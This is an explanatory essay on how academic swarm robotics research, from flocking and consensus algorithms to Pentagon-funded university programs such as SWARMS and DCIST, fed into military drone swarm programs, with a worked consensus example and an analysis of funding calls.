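# How academic swarm robotics research moved into military drone programs

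## What a robot swarm is, and why armed forces wanted one

Swarm robotics is the study of large groups of robots that coordinate through local interactions, without a central controller. Each robot senses its surroundings, exchanges data with the few robots near it, and runs the same short program as the others. These interactions produce the behavior of the whole group, such as holding a formation or spreading out over an area. The field developed in the 1990s and early 2000s from biology, computer graphics, artificial intelligence and control theory (the branch of engineering concerned with steering physical systems), mostly in universities and largely with public money.

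Armed forces took an early interest in swarm robotics. They paid for much of the research, and later they tested and bought drone swarms. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced military swarm programs, according to a count in Hälterlein (2025), *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of how military thinkers took up the idea. It is harder to establish how much of what those programs contain came from universities. Such movement, whether of money, people, designs, code or ideas, is called transfer. Recognizing it takes some knowledge of the research itself, because some so-called drone swarms have little to do with swarm robotics.

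### Three rules for a flock

The best-known swarm rules come from animation. Craig Reynolds, who worked in the graphics division of the computer maker Symbolics, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes his solution, which was to program one bird, make copies, and let the copies react to one another. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules, in this order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Later writers call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion.

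Separation depends only on the positions of a bird's neighbors, and alignment only on their speed and heading. Alignment helps prevent future collisions, since a bird moving at the same speed and heading as its neighbors is unlikely to hit any of them soon. Cohesion steers a bird toward the center of its neighbors. The pull is slight deep inside the flock, where the bird is already near that center, and strong at the edge, where all its neighbors are on one side.

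All three rules apply only to nearby birds. In an early version, Reynolds had every bird steer toward the center of the whole flock, which made a scattered flock collapse toward a single point all at once. When he had each bird respond only to others within a small sphere around it, and less strongly to those farther away, the result was motion that people recognized as flocking. The flock could also split around an obstacle and carry on, which a flock that follows a designated leader can't do.

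The rules often conflict, and Reynolds found that averaging their outputs usually worked but failed in critical situations. If one rule produced a hard left turn and another a hard right, the two canceled and the boid flew into a wall. He instead gave each boid a fixed amount of acceleration per step and allocated it to the rules in order of priority, so in an emergency cohesion got none.

None of this work involved real flight, and it was judged mainly by whether the motion looked right. Control theorists later sought guarantees. *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents, Part I* (Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2003) turned the rules into control laws that combined attraction and repulsion forces with an alignment term. It worked out conditions under which the group avoids collisions, stays together and settles on a common heading. Its vehicles were idealized, and in this first part each vehicle's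 neighbors never changed. Still, the stability result gave engineers a basis for design that a convincing film could not.

### Agreement by arithmetic

Alignment is an instance of a more general problem that engineers call consensus. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) is the field's standard survey of the subject. In an earlier version, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006) define consensus as agreement on a quantity that depends on the state of every agent, and a consensus algorithm as the rule by which each agent exchanges information with its neighbors. The quantity might be a heading, a meeting point, or an estimate of where a target is.

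An earlier physics simulation had suggested how little such a rule needs. Tamás Vicsek and colleagues modeled points that all moved at the same speed and repeatedly reset their headings to the average of their own and their neighbors'. The points ended up moving in the same direction. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) explained why in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*. The links between agents can come and go, and they never have to connect the whole group at once, as long as the links from each successive stretch of time, taken together, do.

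The usual form of the update is short. If robot *i* holds the value *x*ᵢ, then at each round

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ε × (sum of *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ over its neighbors *j*)

where ε is a small step size, below one divided by the largest number of neighbors that any robot has. Each robot takes the difference between each neighbor's value and its own, adds the differences up, and moves a fraction of the way.

For example, four drones, A, B, C and D, fly in a line, and each can communicate only with the drones next to it. They start at 100, 130, 160 and 250 meters and need to reach a common altitude. At each step, every drone adds up the differences between its neighbors' altitudes and its own, then moves by a fraction ε of that sum, here one third. A's only neighbor is 30 meters above it, so A climbs 10 meters to 110. B has one neighbor 30 meters below and one 30 meters above, so the differences cancel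 and it stays at 130. C has B 30 meters below and D 90 meters above, a sum of plus 60, so it climbs 20 meters to 180. D's only neighbor is 90 meters below it, so D drops 30 meters to 220. All four then repeat the calculation from their new altitudes.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 130 | 160 | 250 | 150 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 180 | 220 | 110 |
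| 2 | 116.7 | 140 | 176.7 | 206.7 | 90 |
| 3 | 124.4 | 144.4 | 174.4 | 196.7 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 131.1 | 147.8 | 171.9 | 189.3 | 58.1 |

After twenty rounds the gap is under two meters. The drones are closing in on 160, which is the average of the four starting altitudes, and this is no accident: whatever one drone gains across a link, the drone at the other end loses, so the total never changes. No drone ever receives all four altitudes, or even a count of the group. (Vicsek's version, in which each drone simply averages itself with its neighbors, would settle at 157. The two drones in the middle have more neighbors and so carry more weight.)

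### What local control buys, and what it costs

A swarm's obvious advantage is that losing any one machine does not stop the group. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this central to the military case for swarms. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he argued that an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a whole swarm that has no central controller, and that drones that coordinate by watching one another give off no signal to jam.

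Whether a swarm can still agree after losing a drone depends on the links between the drones, and a swarm with few links has weak points. In the four-drone example, if B crashes after the first round, C and D still meet at 200 meters, but A has no one left in range and stays at 110 for good. If A had also been in range of D, all three survivors would have agreed. A captured or faulty drone is more worrying than a lost one. If D develops a fault and keeps broadcasting 250 while ignoring the others, they slowly climb toward 250. Engineers can program each robot to discard extreme values, but then every robot needs more neighbors. A legitimate operator can also use the influence of a single drone to steer the whole group.

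The other gain is scaling. Reynolds noted that migrating herring form schools 17 miles long with millions of fish, and inferred that the work each fish does can't depend much on the size of the school. His simulated flock lacked this property when it ran on one computer, because every boid had to check every other, so doubling the flock quadrupled the work. If each robot has its own processor and only a handful of neighbors, the load per robot stays the same however many join. But the time to reach agreement still grows, and in a line of forty drones the update above needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds as in a line of four.

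The main drawback of local control is that the group's behavior is hard to predict. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to the group behavior a designer wants. The averaging rule is one of the cases where someone has worked out that relationship mathematically. For more complex rules, designers rely on repeated simulation and adjustment, and Hälterlein points out that even in simulation the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts out.

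Directing a swarm is also difficult. Reynolds complained that his boids seemed to have minds of their own, so he added a "migratory urge", a target that the animator sent to every boid at once. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that robot swarms, too, ultimately act at the direction of human decision makers, and they trace international concern about swarms to the robots' ability to make decisions on their own. Scharre described a range of ways to coordinate a swarm. At one end, a central planner tasks each drone. Next come squad leaders, then voting or auctions among the drones, and at the far end coordination emerges as each drone reacts to the others. A central planner can find a good plan quickly but needs bandwidth, and its detailed plans may fail when the situation changes. Emergent coordination needs almost no bandwidth, but it may take many rounds to find the best answer, and a commander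 can't be sure in advance what the drones will do.

### Swarms, crowds and light shows

Scharre's range includes swarms with a central planner, which most swarm roboticists would not call swarms. Hälterlein quotes a widely used set of criteria by Manuele Brambilla and colleagues, under which the robots are autonomous, can change their environment, sense and communicate only locally, have no access to central control or global knowledge, and cooperate on a task. The broader term "multi-robot system" covers any group of robots working on a common task, including warehouse robots that one computer dispatches.

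For following military programs, the most useful definition of a drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another in flight. This definition leaves open who sets the goals and allows some central direction. It excludes massed drones, where many fly at once but each has its own pilot or its own program, so a hundred separately piloted drones attacking one airfield are not a swarm. Scharre made this distinction in an earlier essay for War on the Rocks, an American defense commentary site, writing that "a deluge is not a swarm." The definition also excludes light shows with hundreds of drones, since each drone follows a precomputed path. A rough test is whether the remaining drones adjust when one is removed. Pentagon officials said that their Perdix micro-drones, which they flew in a group of 103 in 2016, could do this.

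Bates and Quick (2025) use a much stricter definition in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*. They exclude drones that follow a leader and a hundred drones under one operator, and they reported seeing no true swarm anywhere. They compare two imagined forces of 500 drones. In the first, each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself while a single operator runs the formation. In the second, the drones jointly assign one attacker to each target and keep a common picture of the battle while an enemy jams their link to headquarters. They count only the second as a swarm. The example clearly explains a real distinction, but Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software the second force would need, and most of the existing market fails to meet the strict definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, who have no product to sell, list following a leader as one ordinary way for a swarm to coordinate.

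A 2014 experiment at Harvard is at the pure end of the range. Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal got 1,024 robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. A Kilobot is about three centimeters across, moves on stiff legs by vibrating, and exchanges infrared messages with robots a few body-widths away. Every robot carried the same program and a description of the target shape. The researchers placed four robots by hand to mark the starting point. The others used three simple behaviors: moving along the edge of the group, counting how many robots lay between them and the start, and calculating their own coordinates from those of their neighbors. Once inside the shape, a robot stopped when it reached the shape's edge or bumped into the robot ahead of it. Each shape took around twelve hours. The experiment showed that local rules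 can work for a thousand cheap robots with unreliable motors under easy conditions, on a flat table with no time pressure or enemy fire.

### Swarming as a tactic

Military analysts were writing about swarming before armed forces had robots to do it. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its work for the Pentagon, proposed it as a doctrine for the US military. They defined swarming as a deliberately coordinated way of striking from all directions, in repeated pulses, best carried out by many small, dispersed, networked units. They mostly had units of people in mind. Platoon-sized "pods" would join into "clusters", converge on a target, scatter, and come together again for the next strike.

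Arquilla and Ronfeldt compared swarming with three older ways to fight, the melee, massing and maneuver, and ranked the four by how much information each requires. A melee needs hardly any, while swarming depends on fast, robust communications throughout. They thought this explained why swarming had been rare and was about to become common. Their history runs from Parthian and Mongol horse archers to the German U-boats that spread out across the Atlantic and closed in on convoys. Of the 20th-century cases, they credit only the Battle of Britain with a decisive victory in an important campaign. A companion study, Edwards (2000), *Swarming on the Battlefield*, examined ten historical cases. The Pentagon office responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence sponsored both studies through a RAND division that is a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory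 that an outside body runs for a US government sponsor. The commentary in RAND's *Swarming* (2003) treated the Afghan campaign of 2001, in which about 300 special forces soldiers were linked to one another and to aircraft, as a first sign of the new doctrine.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt also drew on ants, bees and wolf packs, with entomologists as their sources. But they warned that military swarming "cannot be modeled closely after swarming in the animal kingdom," because somebody must see the whole battle, even if that person seldom intervenes. This requirement, which they called topsight, is close to the opposite of the roboticists' criterion for a swarm, that no member of the group has global knowledge.

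CNAS's 2014 report *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014) moved robots to the center of the military argument. It expected cooperating autonomous machines to bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. Two previews of the report set out the economics. *Report Preview* (2014) described a long-standing American problem, in which each generation of ships and aircraft costs more and so the fleets shrink, and suggested that cheap unmanned systems could bring numbers back. *The Coming Swarm* (2014) argued that large numbers of these systems impose costs on an enemy by overwhelming its defenses. Swarms could also reduce staffing, since one person can fly one drone but might command fifty if the drones work out the details themselves. University researchers had been working on this coordination, which lets a small crew use many cheap drones. Scharre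 added that many of the underlying technologies would be widely available, and concluded that the United States had better be first.

### A vocabulary in common

Hälterlein attributes the wide appeal of the biologists' word "swarm" to complexity science, a field that formed in the early 1980s to study systems of many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, markets and armies, whose overall behavior is hard to infer from the parts. Once people described all of these as networks that process information, they could apply a principle from one to another, and Hälterlein writes of "translations" between natural and artificial life. Biologists, roboticists and strategists came to share terms such as emergence, self-organization and adaptation. US Navy thinkers recast war as a complex adaptive system in 1998, and RAND researchers drew on the same science two years later. The founding book of swarm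 intelligence, which used the foraging of ants as a model for algorithms and groups of robots, appeared between the two.

The argument persuasively explains why the idea felt natural to so many people at once. It explains less well who got which ideas from whom, and by Hälterlein's own account, military interest and swarm robotics developed together. In 1998, when the academic field barely had a name, the US Air Force announced the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a swarm of small loitering munitions. It dropped the program after a few years and several test flights.

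Technical terms also lose precision as they pass from researchers to the military. In *Swarming Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major Paola Benson explains the coordinated motion of ducks, fish and wolves as "stigmergy". The term refers more narrowly to coordination through marks left in the environment, as when termites build on what other termites have already put down. Ducks in a V watch each other instead. The two methods would require quite different drones, since one kind would need cameras and the other somewhere to leave marks. Benson's source was a chapter by two university engineers, João Hespanha and Francis Doyle, in a book published by the Pentagon's National Defense University. Academic research therefore had a route to the staff college, but little of the engineering seems to have reached it.

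### Four kinds of link

Money, people, designs and code, or ideas can link a university laboratory to a military program. Money is the easiest to document, because grants have numbers and authors thank their sponsors in print. Career moves can also be traced, as when a graduate joins a contractor, or a professor founds a company or spends three years running a defense program. Designs and code can be matched, at least in principle, when an airframe or a piece of software from a campus project turns up in a military one. For ideas, the evidence is usually a citation, a familiar term, or a resemblance.

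Resemblance is the weakest evidence of transfer because it has many other explanations. Reynolds published the three flocking rules in the proceedings of a graphics conference, where anybody could read them. A physicist and a group of control theorists arrived at neighbor averaging by different routes. An air force officer who wants drones to spread out and converge could equally have taken the idea from a journal article or from U-boat tactics. Because the military sense of "swarm" includes centrally planned groups, a program can use the name without using any swarm robotics research.

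Scharre's 2015 essay on commanding swarms mentions Harvard's Kilobots in half a sentence, beside a Naval Postgraduate School plan for a dogfight of fifty drones against fifty. This shows that a well-placed defense analyst had heard of the Harvard work within a year, but not that any Kilobot code, or anyone who wrote it, was involved in weapons work. Ideas may still have contributed more than the other three combined, since a one-line rule can spread without a contract. But showing this requires a second link, such as an engineer who learned the rule in academic research and programmed it for the military.

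## How US defense agencies paid for university swarm research

US defense agencies publish many of their calls for research proposals, and researchers often publish the plans and reports that follow. These documents show when a university research project took on a military purpose and who introduced it. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP (General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception), is a good example. It used military funding to study groups of cooperating robots from the early 2000s into the 2020s. The engineer Vijay Kumar, who directed the laboratory and later became dean of engineering, took part in all of its main swarm projects.

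### Three kinds of research money

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into eight numbered categories, and most university work falls into the first three. Basic research (6.1) is meant to produce general knowledge rather than a particular product. Applied research (6.2) applies that knowledge to a military need, and advanced technology development (6.3) pays for working demonstrations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Pentagon calls these three its science and technology budget. They came to $21.5 billion in fiscal 2024, about 15 percent of the main research appropriation. Most of the rest goes to prototypes, weapons development and upgrades to systems already in use.

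In principle, a swarm algorithm can move up through the Pentagon's research budget categories. A mathematician proves that a rule brings robots into agreement (6.1), an engineer adapts the rule to a small drone (6.2), and a team demonstrates thirty of the drones to officers (6.3). If a program then buys and fields the drones, the Pentagon calls this a transition. But each step usually requires a new sponsor with a new budget, and plenty of research never gets past 6.1.

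Universities matter most at the start of this sequence, in basic research. They received $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion that the Pentagon spent on it in fiscal 2021, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service primer. Universities also depend on the Pentagon, which supplies 58 percent of their federal research money in electrical engineering, 47 percent in mechanical engineering and 46 percent in computer science. Most swarm roboticists work in these fields, so professors who refuse military money give up roughly half of the federal funding available to them.

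### One grant, from call to award

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a Pentagon program that gives teams of universities multi-year grants for basic research. In 2004 the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force invited proposals on 26 topics, under common rules set out in the Office of Naval Research's *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2004). One of the Army's topics was the control of vehicle "swarms inspired by nature".

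The Army therefore had a military aim before any professor had written anything. It explained its interest by network-centric warfare, the idea that well-connected forces fight better, and by Future Combat System, its large modernization program of the time. It wrote that it lacked fundamental understanding. Theorists had only started on what it called the forward problem, working out the group behavior that follows from a set of local rules. The inverse problem, finding local rules that produce a desired behavior, was just as open. The Army wanted to learn from wolves, birds, fish and insects. Its final goal was "engineered battle swarms", and possible uses ranged from robotic weapon platforms to air traffic control.

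Applicants could begin with a white paper of at most four pages, which had to cover the research's potential impact on Pentagon capabilities. An Army official would then tell them informally whether a full proposal was worth submitting. The full proposal, of up to twenty pages, had to describe the science, possible defense applications and the training of students. Applicants also had to explain how any partners in government or industry would help put the results into use. Only American universities could receive the money, though companies and government laboratories could collaborate.

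Panels of government experts judged the proposals mainly on three equally weighted criteria: scientific merit, relevance to the topic and to Pentagon missions, and the effect on the university's ability to do defense-relevant research and train students. They gave less weight to the applicants' qualifications, facilities, and contacts with defense laboratories and industry, and to whether their costs were realistic. Senior Pentagon officials then made the funding recommendations.

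The grants were scheduled to start on May 1, 2005. On May 17, Penn announced a five-year, $5 million MURI grant for a project called SWARMS, in a press release titled *Engineers to Develop Robot Swarms from MARS* (2005). Penn did not say which topic it had answered, but the subject, dates and amount match the Army's swarm topic, for which the sponsors expected to pay about $1 million a year for up to five years. The Army Research Office, which ran that topic, also appears on the University of Pennsylvania's list of SWARMS institutions, alongside Yale, MIT, Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

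The team's research plan, which the University of Pennsylvania put on the project's website, opens with "future military missions" and the difficulty of controlling large groups of vehicles in them. The rest is mostly mathematics and biology. The researchers proposed a general theory of swarming, models of animal groups and of cells, proofs of stability, and methods for designing a swarm's motion. They also wanted to spread out calculations that become too large for a central computer as a group grows. They estimated that the computation needed to locate every vehicle grows with the sixth power of the number of vehicles, so ten times as many vehicles need a million times as much computation.

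The last part of the plan returns to military uses. The team promised to test very small drones that would search for and locate targets and a mobile sensor network that would detect intruders, then to finish with a demonstration that combined the two.

These plans are weak evidence that the closing demonstration took place. The project did hold open meetings, beginning with the University of Pennsylvania's *Workshop on Swarming in Natural and Engineered Systems*, which had Army support. The web page for the university's second workshop (2007) shows the logos of the Army Research Laboratory and Boeing, so the Army and a large contractor had at least a close view of the work.

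*SWARMS Project*, an article on the trade site Defense Industry Daily, presents the military rationale for Penn's research and a $1.5 million Navy contract for a network to manage swarms as if they were related, but nothing in it connects the Navy work with Penn. The Navy's contractor was Augusta Systems, a West Virginia company. Its swarming algorithms came from a partner firm and used maps of "digital pheromones", a form of stigmergy.

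### What a finished grant left behind

Under an older MURI grant, the Air Force paid teams at Caltech, Cornell, MIT and UCLA from 2001 to 2006 to study cooperating vehicles that face an adversary. The final report, *Cooperative Control of Distributed Autonomous Vehicles in Adversarial Environments* (Shamma, 2006), lists 13 faculty members, 8 postdocs, 26 students and more than 100 publications.

Two of those publications are central to swarm robotics. In 2004 Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray, who later co-wrote the field's standard survey on consensus, worked out when agents can agree even though the links among them keep changing. Their main concept was the balanced graph, a network in which every agent's outgoing links carry the same total weight as its incoming ones. Each agent then influences the group as much as the group influences it, so the agents can settle on the true average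 even if some links run only one way. In a 2006 paper, Olfati-Saber used related methods to analyze Reynolds's flocking rules. The Air Force thus helped pay for the mathematics that lets drones agree on an altitude without a leader.

Other parts of the project were closer to combat. In an exercise called the RoboFlag Drill, a team of vehicles had to disable invaders before they reached a defended zone. The researchers calculated the interception paths with standard optimization software. Another group studied how widely vehicles should spread out, since a dispersed team collects more information but can make less use of it.

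Shamma's list of "Interactions and Transitions" is short. One researcher worked with a Lockheed Martin unit on sensors for tracking submarines. Two more had ties to small companies with research awards from the Navy, DARPA or the missile defense agency. Murray had sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board since 2002. Other entries are follow-on grants, including $1 million from the National Science Foundation for sensors that monitor birds. Nobody on the list had put a swarm into a program that buys and fields weapons. After five years the grant had produced papers, trained people and contacts, roughly the results expected of a 6.1 grant.

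*Flight Demonstrations of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarming Concepts* (Bamberger, Watson and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments between 2001 and 2005 at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Pentagon. Engineers there flew small drones that coordinated by several methods, including one from control theory that used consensus variables. This is close to the evidence needed to show that swarm research moved into military programs, because engineers at a defense laboratory programmed the method into aircraft. But these were the laboratory's independent research projects, so they don't show that any armed service had ordered a swarm.

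### Penn's other sponsors

SWARMS grew out of a project with a more immediate military purpose. The project was part of MARS, a DARPA program for mobile robot software, and Penn ran it with Georgia Tech and the University of Southern California. Penn's GRASP Laboratory listed the project's applications as reconnaissance, surveillance, target acquisition and the removal of explosives. The lab wanted software that would let one person control a fleet, eventually of tens or hundreds of robots.

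The project ended with a demonstration at an Army training village at Fort Benning, Georgia. *Adaptive Teams of Autonomous Aerial and Ground Robots for Situational Awareness*, by Hsieh, Cowley and colleagues, describes a team of two model airplanes with 2.7-meter wingspans and eight ground robots, with a modified Hummer as the base station. The airplanes took images for maps, and the ground robots measured radio strength around the village so that planners would know where robots might lose their network connection. An operator then composed a mission on screen, and the software turned it into a script that each robot received in advance. The robots carried out the script task by task, and at certain points each one reported its status by radio and waited for the others to catch up. The team watched over the village, searched for a person by the color of his uniform, and sent the results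 to a distant operator.

Swarm roboticists would classify this as a multi-robot system with a central plan. Integration was the hard part because the robots came from three universities and ran three software platforms. Penn, a Navy research center and the company BBN jointly developed the radio units that connected the robots.

Penn's airplanes were flying at Fort Benning by August 2003, almost two years before the SWARMS grant began to pay for basic theory, the reverse of the order in the budget categories. Kumar said in the 2005 press release that MARS had been about robots reacting to the obstacles around them, and that SWARMS would have them exchange their pictures of the world. The demonstration so helped set the questions for the basic research.

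In the same period, DARPA paid for swarm robotics through a program on software for distributed robots. In December 2003 it invited proposals under *Heterogeneous Urban RSTA Team (HURT)* (2003), in which unmanned vehicles, mainly aircraft, would carry out reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition in cities at the request of troops. The MARS team had a similar goal at Fort Benning, but that does not show that HURT used any of the MARS software.

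After SWARMS, Penn supplied network technology for an Army program on palm-sized robots. Georgia Tech said scores of these robots might one day swarm into dangerous places. Penn also entered a 2010 contest for robot teams in cities. The abstract of *The University of Pennsylvania MAGIC 2010 multi-robot unmanned vehicle system* describes two kinds of ground robots, sensors and "disrupters", that could map an area and respond to threats with little human guidance.

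The largest sum labeled "swarm" went to TerraSwarm, a research center based at Berkeley, which received $27.5 million over five years from DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium. According to the GRASP Laboratory, nine universities shared the money, and Penn's part was $2.75 million. Its stated aim was to study the uses and risks of "swarm-based" computing as well as robotics, including operating systems and the links between people, mobile devices and the cloud. Kumar's group planned to write algorithms that let different kinds of machines act as one group and to test them on quadrotors from KMel Robotics, a GRASP spinoff, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *$2.75 Million for Researchers as Part of New 'Swarm' Computing Center*. These announcements describe the center's plans, not its results, and counting the whole $27.5 million as funding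 for military drone swarms would overstate that funding.

### The Army's $27 million alliance

The Army Research Laboratory's award to Penn, also for five years, was much more directly about drone swarms. The program is called Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST). MIT and Georgia Tech were Penn's main university partners, and researchers from Berkeley, San Diego and the University of Southern California also took part.

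When Penn Engineering announced the award, it gave examples such as rescuing hostages, gathering information after terrorist attacks or natural disasters, and humanitarian missions. Kumar, who directed the program, described robots that keep working when some of their teammates crash or when GPS fails. The laboratory's own account is more direct about military use. *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance* (Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) opens with the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh as proof that drones will help decide future operations. Its stated aims are to "counter and neutralize an adverse force" and to "create dilemmas for the adversary", and it describes the means as basic research.

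Kumar co-wrote that report with three others. The two descriptions are compatible, since a robot team that keeps working after losing members is useful both in a collapsed building and under fire. But a student who read only Penn's announcement would have learned little about the use in combat.

In the DCIST alliance, an Army scientist and a professor jointly led each of the three research areas, whereas under a MURI grant, government experts chose the winners and then received annual reports. George Pappas, who had worked on flocking theory in 2003, led the resilience area with Jonathan Fink of the Army laboratory. This arrangement makes it easier to transfer research to the Army because its staff don't have to discover the work in a journal.

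By September 2020, one team in the alliance had used three robots to jointly build a three-dimensional map of a city scene with labeled objects. Another had trained simulated drones to fly in four indoor environments. Drones trained in only one environment did badly in the other three, while a single set of rules that the drones learned jointly in all four did better everywhere. Other groups studied how many defenders it takes to stop attackers, and how a team can keep tracking targets while an enemy blocks its sensors and radios. At a test site in Medfield, Massachusetts, researchers set up a scenario in which a quadrotor picks the routes where it is hardest to see, and a ground robot calls it over to inspect objects. Much of this work was simulation or small-scale testing. Piekarski and colleagues describe the program's output as technologies, experimental proofs and trained researchers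 that the Army can build on.

Smaller contracts can have narrower aims. In 2022 the Army Research Laboratory paid $250,000 for a University of Nebraska project in which a "mothership" drone would drop smaller drones in flight to join others launched from the ground. The National Strategic Research Institute, the university's defense research center, said the purpose was surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. The drones had to work outdoors without wifi and use cheap off-the-shelf parts. Seven students worked on the project, five of them doctoral candidates. The project seems to involve little basic research, which the Defense Department funds under budget category 6.1, but to a student it may have looked much like SWARMS.

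### What the National Science Foundation paid for

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American engineering research, supported swarm work in the same years. In the 1990s, NSF and DARPA both funded Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech. The group's 1997 proposal to DARPA, *Real-time Cooperative Behavior for Tactical Mobile Robot Teams*, describes the NSF and DARPA projects side by side.

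For NSF, the group studied how much robots need to communicate. Simulated robots carried out each of three tasks, "forage", "consume" and "graze", with no messages, with a single bit about what they were doing, and with the location of their goal. Messages helped a great deal when the work left few traces, and were unnecessary when robots could see from their surroundings what others had done. Complicated messages were hardly better than simple ones.

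For DARPA, the same group taught robots to drive in the formations that Army manuals prescribe for scouts, such as the wedge and the column. Two unmanned vehicles from Lockheed Martin did this in Denver in the summer of 1995. The 1997 proposal, for $1.2 million with Honeywell as partner, combined the two lines of work. It described robot teams that could carry out ambushes and urban assaults while exchanging very little data. The group drew on a finding from its civilian grant for this, and presented it as an answer to enemy jamming and to the growing size of robot teams. The group's mission software, MissionLab, which had begun under DARPA, was later the planning tool at Fort Benning.

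NSF's later swarm grants had mostly civilian or purely scientific aims. The grant behind Harvard's thousand Kilobots, listed in the database Grantome, took social insects as its inspiration. Another grant was for air and ground robots that would restore communications in a disaster area, according to Grantome's summary. A third, of $272,001 to UCLA for 2014 to 2018, used the pollination of a crop field by tiny aircraft as its test case, though the applicants mentioned security operations among the possible benefits. The phrase "critical civilian and military tasks" appears in the report on a fourth grant. So NSF's researchers could see the military uses too, but they did not have to argue for them to win grants.

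### What the calls for proposals reveal

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) is the broadest study of how the Pentagon words its funding calls. The researchers began with 46,175 calls from the government's public grants database and kept only the Pentagon's, leaving 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the texts, find programs that recur from year to year, and group passages by theme, then read selected calls closely. Three series were labeled "basic research": MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, and Minerva, which funds social science. A separate set came from searching DARPA's calls for "AI".

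Widder and colleagues mainly argue that the word "basic" lets researchers think of their work as unconnected to war, while the rest of a funding call steers them toward it. The 2024 call for the Bush fellowship, for example, invites "blue sky" research without specific applications but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. The sponsors also hoped the fellowship would train students for the defense workforce.

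They also found a recurring formula, which they named "one small problem". A funding call praises a method, then justifies another round of funding by pointing out that the method fails under realistic conditions. In 2011 MURI's sponsors noted that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people. Ten years later they praised the success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. The calls often use biology as proof that a solution exists, because if an animal can do something, it seems that a machine could do it too with enough research.

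The Army's 2004 swarm topic came three years before the collection and closely fits this description. In it, the Army argued that flocks and wolf packs show leaderless coordination is possible, that engineers couldn't yet reproduce it, and that it was therefore time for a large research effort. The DCIST report supports the point about labels because it mentions "basic research" and dilemmas for the adversary in the same sentence.

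Nearly every funder, civilian or military, justifies a grant by pointing to progress and to what is still missing, so that formula is weak evidence of military influence. Widder and colleagues also downloaded grant calls from other federal agencies but left them out of their analysis, so they can't say how much of the pattern is specific to the Pentagon. The military element is the kind of problem the sponsors choose, such as coordination under jamming.

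A funding call shows what an agency hoped to buy, but not who applied, what the winners did, or whether any weapons program used the results. Widder and colleagues note that research on awarded contracts would deepen their study of calls. They chose documents for what they might reveal and describe their analysis as "indicative", so it doesn't measure how common the patterns are. The SWARMS papers suggest why it matters to look beyond the calls. The Army asked for battle swarms, and the researchers responded with a page about military missions and a program made up largely of graph theory, control theory and biology.

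### How far researchers set the agenda

Widder and colleagues call the relationship between professors and the Pentagon "mutual enlistment", in which professors take an active part. They observed that new techniques appeared in the Pentagon's funding calls shortly after becoming prominent in universities. The dates in the swarm case fit this account. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse explained neighbor averaging in 2003, and Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas published their flocking laws the same year. The Army's swarm topic followed in 2004. Jadbabaie, Morse and Pappas then sat on the steering committee of the first SWARMS workshop with Kumar. When the Army wrote that theorists had only started on the problem, it was describing work like theirs. The researchers probably influenced the Army's topic at least as much as it influenced them, although the dates can't show whether any of them spoke to the Army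 beforehand.

Defenders of such funding can also point to openness. MURI grants were unclassified, and the Air Force project alone led to over a hundred publications that anyone could read, in keeping with university rules on publication. Kumar, who has also spoken publicly about the technology's drawbacks, made the usual argument for civilian value in 2005. He granted that there was "an obvious military application", but said the same principles would work for finding a terrorist or the source of a chemical spill. The mathematics supports him, since a rule for agreeing on an average does not specify a target.

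These points rebut the claim that the Pentagon dictated the research, but not the claim that it benefited, since weapons engineers can read open papers too. Even where the mathematics was neutral, the money favored problems such as hostile jamming, the loss of team members and the detection of intruders over problems such as building cheap robots for farms. It is impossible to know whether the same theory would have appeared on NSF money alone, though NSF's record suggests that some of it would have.

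### The size of the budget

University grants were a small part of what the Pentagon spent on cooperating machines. Dan Gettinger, then co-director of the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, calculated that Pentagon investment in autonomy, teaming and swarms rose from $211 million in fiscal 2013 to $457 million in the 2018 budget, an average increase of about 17 percent a year, according to Route Fifty's *Laying the foundation for drone swarms*. These totals also include single autonomous vehicles and aircraft that accompany a human pilot, so the amount for swarms alone must be lower.

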